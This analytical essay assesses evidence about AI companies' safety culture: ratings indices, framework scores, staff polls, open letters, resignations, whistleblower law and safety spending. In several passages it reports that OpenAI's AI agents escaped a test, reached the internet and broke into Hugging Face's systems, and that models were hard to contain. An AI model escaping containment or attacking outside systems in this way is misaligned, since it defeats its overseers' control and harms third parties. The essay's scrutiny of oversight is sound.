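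xAI's silence cost it less than it might have. It had answered the questionnaire for the previous edition, when, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, five leading companies took part for the first time. The institute reused those older answers when it rated xAI's whistleblowing policy. The company still fell from fourth place to seventh, but graders had other reasons to mark it down, including gaps in its testing and reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of minors.

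A company that wants a better grade can therefore begin by filling in the form and publishing policies it already has. That would be useful to outsiders, but a higher score would not show that managers had started to resolve conflicts between safety and other goals differently.

### Whether the index tracks conduct

The index's indicator for reporting culture focuses on what companies have done. Its evidence includes retaliation claims, non-disparagement agreements (which forbid people to criticise the company) and resignations linked to safety. This evidence can offset a well-worded policy. Meta scored 4.7 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but at least one grader marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

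Public disputes are an uneven source, however. The evidence on Google includes a British sales employee who said the company retaliated after she reported a manager for telling clients about his sex life. Her claims had nothing to do with AI safety, and a judge dismissed them. Google also employs far more people than Mistral or DeepSeek, so more disputes will reach the press even if it treats staff equally well. The institute found no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Some graders counted this slightly in the companies' favour, while others thought there was little to evaluate. A company may have no reported incidents because its staff trust their managers or because they are too frightened to complain.

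Figures on how companies handle internal reports would be more informative. The Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. All nine AI companies scored 0 on whether they regularly measure things such as the outcomes of reports, retaliation and the satisfaction of those who reported. Even these figures would need careful interpretation, since more reports could mean more problems or more trust in the system. It would help to know how many reports led to a change and how many of the people who reported were still at the company a year later.

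The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 is a rough check on how well the index predicts safety problems. Using evidence from before June 3, the graders gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, and the institute named it the leader in that area because of its wide range of tests and outside testers. Within weeks, OpenAI's models had escaped during a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A C+ is a middling grade, and one incident cannot show that the ranking was wrong. OpenAI may also have had more chances for something to go wrong because it tested more. But the grade did not indicate that its testing was particularly dangerous.

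In their written comments, the graders came closer to identifying the problem. They thought the whole industry paid too little attention to risks from models in internal use. OpenAI had disclosed that external testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute urged it to assess those risks before such use. The graders were worried about the right part of the company, although late testing is a different failure from letting a test reach the internet. An internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet in late May. The graders could not have known this, because their evidence came from public sources and the company's own answers.

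The institute warns that its method may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The index is better at showing whether a company discloses its practices and has certain safeguards than how it makes decisions when those safeguards conflict with its other goals.

### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, took a narrower approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. Its researchers assessed only the safety frameworks of twelve companies, leaving out material such as research papers and reports on particular models. They marked each framework against 65 criteria from other high-risk industries. Marks run from 0%, for something the framework never mentions, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and firm wording such as "we will" earns more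 than vague wording such as "we may consider".

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational, so a low score does not mean a framework is worse than expected for a young industry.

One researcher marked the governance criteria and another marked the rest, and two more then checked the results. The team revised the marks until few disagreements remained, so nobody can tell how often two people working separately would have agreed. But SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 marks, so readers can challenge them, which they can't do with the index's confidential grades. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third overall and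 second on governance.

Three of the governance criteria concern culture: what leaders say about risk, whether risk is part of everyday work (which SaferAI calls risk culture), and whether staff can raise concerns ("speak-up culture"). Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, while xAI scored 50%. The study's main text gives one reason for xAI's score: its framework raises the possibility of surveying employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI".

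Such a survey could give a company earlier warning of a dangerous capability, since engineers may see it coming before their managers do. But xAI had not committed to running the survey, and it would cover the future of AI rather than whether managers listen to objections or whether staff are afraid to raise them. On SaferAI's scale, 50% means the framework addresses a criterion moderately well, with evidence that the company has partly put it into practice. An optional survey on another subject seems closer to 10% or 25%, unless other passages in the framework justified the higher score. Anthropic also scored 50%, for a commitment to regular mandatory training in information security, which is a firmer promise but concerns only one kind of risk.

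SaferAI gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. It gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but doesn't promise protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute ranked the two companies in the reverse order, giving OpenAI's whistleblowing policy 5.4 out of 10 and xAI's 1.0. The results differ mainly because SaferAI read only the frameworks, while the institute also read OpenAI's separate policy, which forbids retaliation. Neither score is based on asking staff how safe they feel speaking up.

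Five companies appear in both ratings. Both rank them in the same overall order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks. On governance alone, the correlation is 0.6. Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on governance, but xAI comes third in one and last in the other. Five companies are too few to settle which rating is better.

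SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a company's framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it or whether the process behind it is any good. A company that added the best passages from the other frameworks to its own would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance. Its lawyers could do most of this without anyone in the laboratory working differently.

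Wording still matters, because outsiders can later check whether a company kept a precise commitment, and such a commitment can have legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is unclear what would count as one. A company that writes "we will delay release until this test is complete" takes on a risk that it would avoid by writing "we may consider delay". SaferAI's scores are therefore most useful as a measure of how firmly a company has committed itself. The marks for culture are the least useful part, because culture is hard to turn into a promise that a company could break.

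### The EU's description of a healthy risk culture

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined to sign.

Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. The listed signs of one include leaders explaining the company's framework to staff, people being free to challenge decisions about risk, and staff using internal reporting channels. They also include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know how to do so and are familiar with the framework, and the company telling workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy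 and making the policy easy to find, perhaps on its website.

A regulator could verify some of these examples more fully than others. It could quickly check whether a policy is on a website, and a dated email would show that staff received their annual reminder. For a survey, it could request the questions, the response rate and the results for each team, and ask who collected the answers and whether managers could see them. But it could not tell from the results whether people had answered honestly. To find out whether staff can challenge a decision, it would have to trace some real objections through the company's records and talk to the people who raised them.

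These are examples, not separate requirements, so a signatory need not run a survey. The code also sets no minimum response rate or score, and does not require that an outsider collect the answers. A company under pressure to show a healthy culture will prefer the least demanding examples, such as making a whistleblowing policy available to workers. Of the five companies that have signed at least the safety chapter, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published such a policy. The other three are not necessarily in breach, since a company can share its policy with workers internally.

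Staff surveys could become much more useful if regulators asked every company to include a few identical questions, have an outside organisation collect the answers, and report results separately for the teams that test models. Regulators could then compare answers from one year to the next. Without common questions, each company can choose wording that suits it. For example, "I know how to report a concern" is likely to get more agreement than "the last concern I reported changed a decision".

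### Polls of staff

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute describes best practice as including at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Its evidence on the nine companies contains no such survey, so the graders had none to credit. The companies may well survey their staff privately, but outsiders can't use results that aren't published.

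The 70% standard also has weaknesses that a company could exploit. It does not specify who should run the survey, and the words "at least one" allow a company to run several and publish the best. Suppose 65% of a large company's staff would agree with the statement. A survey of 100 randomly chosen employees would have about a one in six chance of reaching 70% by luck. If the company ran four such surveys in a year, the chance that at least one would reach 70% would be slightly better than even. Announcing each survey in advance and publishing all the results would remedy this.

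A company-wide figure could also hide one team's fear of speaking up. In a company of 2,000, 95% of staff could report feeling free to speak up even if all 100 people who test models for dangerous capabilities were afraid to.

Anthropic has polled its own staff about what they expect from AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, it reported that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff at a careful company or a reckless one could expect this, so the poll is no evidence of how much priority Anthropic gives safety. It does show that an AI company can question its staff in August and publish the answers in October. Anthropic could have asked in the same poll whether a launch had gone ahead that year despite an unresolved safety objection, though it might have been less willing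 to publish the result.

In a more relevant poll by the Movchan Agency, a communications firm, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern. What this figure means depends on who the workers were and how the agency found them. "AI workers" might mean researchers at the leading developers, or anybody whose job involves AI software. People who have kept quiet about a concern may also be more likely to volunteer for a poll on the subject. A communications firm benefits from a figure that attracts attention, which does not make the figure false but is a good reason to check the questionnaire before quoting it.

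The result also depends on what counted as a concern and what period the question covered. Suppose each employee has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about a concern in any year, independent of other years. After five years, 83% of employees would have done so at least once. A question about a whole career could therefore produce a figure like 82% in an industry where most people speak up in most years. If the concerns included pay, workload or product quality, the figure would be even weaker evidence about safety. Asking workers in banking or medicine the same question would show whether AI is unusual.

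At most, the 82% suggests that many respondents had held something back at some point. It does not show that 82% of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company have kept quiet about a danger, and it cannot be used to rank the companies. To measure that share at each company and compare them, a pollster would need a random sample from a full staff list and a question about a specific kind of event in the past year.

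## What insiders say when speaking is costly

Employees risk almost nothing by answering an anonymous poll, but they can lose a great deal by resigning, giving up shares or testifying under oath. Outsiders tend to believe people who accept such losses. The losses are a good reason to think these people are sincere, but a weaker reason to think their employer is careless, because insiders at a careful company might have done the same.

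### Cost and likelihood

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to them and which are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but the less productive workers find it harder, so an amount y of education costs them y and costs the others y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

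Studying therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. It is worthwhile for less productive workers only if y\* is below 1, and for more productive workers only if y\* is below 2. If y\* is between 1 and 2, only the productive workers study, and employers can identify them by their education. If y\* were 0.5 everyone would study, and if it were 3 nobody would. The signal has to be easier to send for people who are telling the truth, so making it hard for everyone is not enough.

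*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the theory to governments and AI companies. It distinguishes four kinds of signal: a loss the sender takes at once, a loss spread over time, a loss the sender can later recover, and a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. An insider who gives up shares takes the loss at once. One who resigns without another job may recover much of the loss if a rival company hires them.

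Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. The paper compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. According to the New York Times, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the criticism was harmful, and the company's leaders discussed removing her. She left the board in November 2023, after it had tried and failed to dismiss Altman in a dispute that involved much more than the paper.

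A likelihood ratio expresses how far a statement should change an outsider's mind. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the company is careless about safety, divided by the probability of hearing it if the company is careful:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | careless) / P(statement | careful)

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is as likely to be careless about safety as careful. If the outsider then hears a statement that insiders at careless companies are twice as likely to make, the odds that the company is careless rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If those insiders are only 1.1 times as likely to make the statement, the probability rises to just 52%, so the outsider learns almost nothing.

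Insiders' protests can better distinguish careless companies from careful ones when protesting has personal consequences, because those consequences deter people who feel less strongly. If signing a petition had no consequences, 88% of staff might sign at a careless company and 80% at a careful one, a ratio of 1.1. If 2% would resign in protest at the careless company and 1% at the careful one, the ratio is 2.

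### Letters that executives also sign

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing it. The Decoder pointed out that they wanted the ability to slow progress but did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

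akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total a day later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also published a supportive statement of its own, which thezvi quotes. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

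Most signers were therefore agreeing in public with their own bosses, and were asking the government, not their employer, for something. Staff at a careful company could sign as easily as staff at a careless one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. People often sign because colleagues and managers have, so the list is closer to one statement than to 1,134. Treating each signature as independent evidence of carelessness in the industry, with a ratio of just 1.1, would wrongly multiply the odds of carelessness by about 10⁴⁷.

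The number of anonymous signatures is more informative than the total. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously even though their leaders had signed by name. They may have feared their employer, but they may also have been thinking of future employers or online harassment.

Seventy people also added comments, which vary a great deal. An Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while a researcher at OpenAI feared every future without a negotiated slowdown in the near term. A few criticised their own side by name. A Google engineer worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and another Anthropic employee wrote that safety across the industry gets momentary attention "before it's right back to the race again". Public remarks like these could annoy a manager, so they are better evidence than the signatures.

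An earlier letter was riskier to sign, because the signers were making demands of their own employers and no chief executive had signed first. In June 2024 a small group of current and former staff, nearly all from OpenAI, asked AI companies to accept "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who made risks public after other channels had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signers were anonymous.

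Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that the whistleblowers gave few examples of what had gone wrong. It also described a cycle familiar from Meta, Google and Twitter, in which a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and gradually stops funding their work, and they complain publicly only after that. If that is typical, a company's priorities will have changed some time before anyone signs an open letter.

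### Anonymous interviews

Talking to a reporter is riskier than signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed, because a source who breaks a confidentiality agreement can lose their job or be sued. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

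Anonymity protects honest sources, but it also lets sources exaggerate with little risk to themselves. Readers have to rely on the reporter, who knows who the sources are and can check their accounts against each other. Even two dozen people may be repeating the same few facts if they all sat in the same few meetings. The two OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring were stronger evidence because reporters saw the emails directly.

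Mills's sources reported that the models were difficult to contain in internal tests, and test records would confirm or refute that. Their fear that executives will choose profits over safety is harder to check because it is a prediction. In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. That claim could also be checked.

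Reporters look for people with concerns to share, and an editor is unlikely to run a story about contented engineers. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees and 5% of them, or 100 people, are deeply worried. A persistent reporter could find two dozen of them and write a story that includes none of the other 1,900 employees. The same story could come from a company where most staff are worried.

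Alarm can also help safety researchers who want a bigger budget, and investors may hear "too powerful to release" as praise for the product. The Chinese article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026) mocks the AI world's habit of greeting each new model like a nuclear explosion. These incentives make warnings more likely even when a company is being careful, though they don't make the warnings false.

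### Resignations

People usually lose more by resigning under their own names than by giving an anonymous interview, though how much more varies. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems follow human intentions, and resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety culture had lost out to products. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed the 2026 letter. Criticism of OpenAI is unlikely to harm anyone's career at a rival that presents itself as the safer company, so he probably regained much of what he lost by resigning.

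Speaking out appears to have cost Jacob Coxon more. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been there for four months and gave up his shares. Anthropic went public within the next three months, so leaving when he did was expensive. In July, he had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" as one of more than a thousand signatories. After his resignation, dozens of members of Congress called for action.

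His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere. It doesn't show that he was right about Anthropic, and four months is a short time to learn how a company resolves conflicts between safety and other goals. An unnamed senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the person who makes them. NPR reported that a breach at a different company, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, also contributed to his decision.

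Coxon made two kinds of claim. The first, that AI might kill everyone, is a belief about the technology. Many people at Anthropic hold it, including careful ones, and it was safe to express there. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, publicly agreed while keeping his job, and in the same month quoted a similar warning by Amodei. Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). A current employee would risk more by repeating this accusation, which is about the companies' conduct. Hubinger called Coxon "correct", but it is unclear how much of the accusation he meant to endorse.

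David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and 爱范儿 says he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework. In his Atlantic essay of October 2026, he argued that AI companies need the rigour of nuclear plants and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. Bot Mutiny quotes his warning that the scale of the failures "is growing as systems get more capable".

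Robinson was criticising a system he had helped build, and people seldom enjoy admitting that their own work was inadequate, so his essay is more credible than the same essay by a rival's employee. His description of the launches is also specific enough to test, for example by counting the days between the final safety results and each release. According to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on the most advanced ones until it had more safeguards. The pause is a stronger answer than the assurance because the company had to give something up.

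Some readers were less impressed by Robinson's sacrifice. 爱范儿 reports a suggestion that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This is sensible, because someone who has already sold enough shares to retire gives up much less by resigning than a new recruit with debts. Disclosure would also show which leavers have a financial reason not to criticise the company, since those who still hold shares lose money if the criticism damages it.

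Resignations by safety staff do not all concern the same problem, so it is a mistake to count them all as protests about dangerous models. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter about how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say what had happened. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

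Counting resignations is also unfair to companies that hire people who worry about safety. If one company recruits 200 people who would resign publicly over a serious lapse and another recruits five, the first will produce far more warnings even if both are equally careless. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and have attracted staff with similar concerns, so people who leave Anthropic would probably be more outspoken than those who leave most rivals, even if Anthropic were more careful.

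### Oaths and securities filings

A witness under oath can go to prison for lying and cannot choose the questions. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman over its move away from its non-profit origins, and several insiders gave sworn evidence in the case. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition about the attempt to remove Altman two years earlier. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

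Days after voting to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, Sutskever joined more than 700 colleagues in signing a letter demanding his return. Staff had strong reasons to sign, because the company's collapse would have made their shares worthless. An outsider who saw only the letter would have thought that almost everyone at OpenAI trusted Altman.

Under cross-examination, Sutskever also said that much of the memo's evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He acknowledged that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. A law firm's review in 2024 concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. The testimony is therefore good evidence of distrust among the leaders, but only indirect evidence of how much they prioritised safety.

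Companies can also be penalised for false statements in securities filings. In the United States, investors can sue a company if the registration documents it files to go public misstate an important fact, even if nobody intended to deceive them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP paid $525 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about how fast oil was escaping.

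These penalties make some sentences in a filing far more informative than others. "We completed every required test before each release" would be dangerous to publish if it were false. "Safety is our highest priority" is so vague that a court would probably not hold the company to it. Disclosing a risk protects the company if investors later complain, so lawyers at careful and careless companies alike will want to include warnings such as "we may be unable to control our models".

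### Contracts and whistleblower law

Before 2024, the public remarks of former OpenAI staff were a poor guide to what they thought. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that the company had asked people who left to promise never to criticise it. The promise itself had to stay secret, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms allowed praise, so they suppressed only unfavourable opinions.

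Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. He told the New York Times that the shares he risked losing were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His refusal was a very costly signal at the time, although he kept the shares in the end. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where it was mutual. A group of whistleblowers later asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

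In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included clauses similar to OpenAI's, and said that those who had signed were free to criticise Anthropic.

Other restrictions are harder to see. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and of the growing influence of its communications and lobbying staff. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving later that year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Even if a company removes restrictive clauses from its contracts, staff will still hesitate to speak if every paper needs approval.

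California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some insiders legal protection. AI developers may not punish an employee, or use a contract to silence them, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

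The protection is narrow in three ways:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and all contractors.
- "Catastrophic" means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Talking to a journalist does not count, and neither does talking to a third-party evaluator.

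If an OpenAI employee had reported in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet, they would have had to argue that this could lead to harm on that scale or that the company was breaking the act. Robinson's complaint that the culture is broken would almost certainly not qualify.

Better protection would make speaking less risky, so each report would be weaker evidence of the speaker's sincerity. Outsiders would still gain, because they would hear from worried people who cannot afford to lose their jobs. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports, which should at least show whether anyone uses the law.

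### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang concerned the kind of speech that SB 53 leaves out. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three described their work and denied being the source of a leak to the press. Each also separately described on X the reason OpenAI had given.

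| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Testing whether models pursue unintended goals | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | What he sent them, and what colleagues in similar roles sent |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator, in its investigation of the breach | The way he communicated with METR | His instructions for that role, and his messages |
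| Wang | Helping to lead work on the company's safety arguments | Opening an executive's email | Access logs, and any request to remove her access |

Balesni denied sharing company secrets and wrote that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said nobody had given him details or put anything in writing. Wang said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

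OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

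These statements do little to settle the dispute. A company would deny punishing critics whether or not it had, and employees dismissed for real misconduct may sincerely believe that the reason was a pretext. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI usually overlooked. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who had not been outspoken about safety.

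According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what type of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to make the evidence public, but it could still show it to someone independent whom the staff trust.

In an earlier dispute of this kind, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. Two such disputes might mean that OpenAI uses its information rules against critics, or that safety researchers, who often work with outsiders, break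 those rules more than other staff do.

The three also wrote in the letter that until their dismissal they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that they were "immensely proud" to have worked at OpenAI. They had good reason to be bitter, so their praise deserves more weight than similar words from an executive. Their account is also compatible with Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint, since a company can allow internal disagreement while restricting what staff publish.

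The dismissals will probably make the remaining staff more cautious. Most of them cannot see the evidence, so they have to allow for both the researchers' account, in which raising concerns can end a career, and OpenAI's, in which mishandling sensitive information can end one without much warning. Safety staff who work with outsiders can hardly avoid handling such information. An engineer who gets a question from an evaluator now has good reason to ask a lawyer first, or to give a shorter answer.

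### What silence means

When nobody at a company complains, staff may be content or they may be afraid. Suppose five people on a team would know about a serious safety problem if there was one, and each would independently have a 40% chance of speaking up. The chance that all five stay silent about a real problem is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If an outsider initially puts the probability of a problem at 50%, and nobody would complain without one, silence lowers that probability to about 7%.

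Suppose a controversial dismissal halves each person's chance of speaking up about a real problem, to 20%. The chance that all five stay silent about one rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and an outsider who hears nothing should still think there is a 25% chance of a problem. The outsider hears the same silence as before, but it is much less reassuring. In practice both figures would be higher, because colleagues influence one another, and if one is frightened the others probably are too.

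A fall in complaints at OpenAI after October 2026 would therefore be ambiguous, and managers who track internal reports could easily mistake it for progress. Anyone who does speak up has taken a bigger risk than before and is more likely to be serious. Silence is even harder to interpret at companies with no reported incidents, such as DeepSeek, because outsiders who don't know how objectors are treated there can't tell what probability to use in the calculation.

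## Spending, staffing and time as evidence of priorities

When staff are too frightened to speak, outsiders can use revealed-preference indicators, which are measures for inferring a company's priorities from how it uses its money, people and time. These indicators do not depend on anyone answering a question honestly, but AI companies do not publish most of the relevant figures, and the same choice can have several motives.

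### When a choice reveals a priority

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 to study shoppers. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p. If another basket, y, would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. If the shopper could not afford y, the purchase is no evidence of which basket they prefer.

A company's choice likewise reveals a priority only if the company had an alternative and gave something up. Let s be the value a company puts on the extra safety from a decision, b the value of everything else it gains, such as good publicity or a better product, and c what it gives up. The company goes ahead if s + b > c, so the decision shows only that

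s > c − b

Suppose a delay costs $100 million in lost sales but prevents $80 million in losses from refunds and departing customers. By delaying, the company shows that it values the extra safety at more than $20 million. If the delay prevented $120 million in losses, even a company that cared nothing for safety would delay.

A company's choices also depend on how dangerous it believes its models are. A company that spends little on safety may not care about it, or may sincerely think that its models are harmless, and we can't tell which from spending figures.

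### Computing power and money

AI companies compete for computing power, so giving more of it to safety work means giving less to something else. But only the company can see how it divides its computing power. Accounting rules require listed companies to report how much they spend on research, but not its purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean 5% or 40%. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power to one safety team.

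More recently, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing power. If the monitored work took up 30% of the total, monitoring would take another 6%. Monitoring also protects OpenAI's own systems from its agents, so even a company indifferent to everyone else's safety would want it.

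Money spent after an accident is weaker evidence, because the company has little choice. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. According to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $19 billion. The computing for the investigation was therefore probably less than 0.1% of that quarter's costs. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had also brought "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no amount.

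Figures for individual researchers could be more useful. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. If OpenAI published these numbers separately for its safety researchers, outsiders could see whether those researchers get the same resources as their colleagues. The order in which teams get scarce resources is also evidence of priorities. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems that summer, it said that safety and alignment work would go first, so other teams had to wait.

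A company can raise the share of resources it reports devoting to safety by relabelling projects or by choosing a favourable month to measure. The share can also fall while safety work grows. If a company's total computing power doubles and the amount allocated to safety rises by half, a 10% share becomes 7.5%.

### Staff and departures

Outsiders can estimate the number of safety staff more easily, because many people list their jobs online and announce their departures. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the best-known count. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had been working at OpenAI on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024.

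If 15% of such a group normally left each year, about three of the 30 would have gone in eight months, not 14. The departures are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Leaders may have lost interest in safety, but staff could also have followed departing managers or been recruited by rival companies. OpenAI had also dissolved the team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI, and some of its members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo was a critic relying on his own knowledge, so a count from staff lists would be more reliable. It should also include new hires, since a team that loses 14 people and recruits 20 is larger but may have lost most of its experience.

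The seniority of safety staff is harder to measure, because a company can appoint a vice-president for safety without giving them any power over launches. A more informative measure would be how often the most senior safety person has asked to delay a launch, and how often the company agreed.

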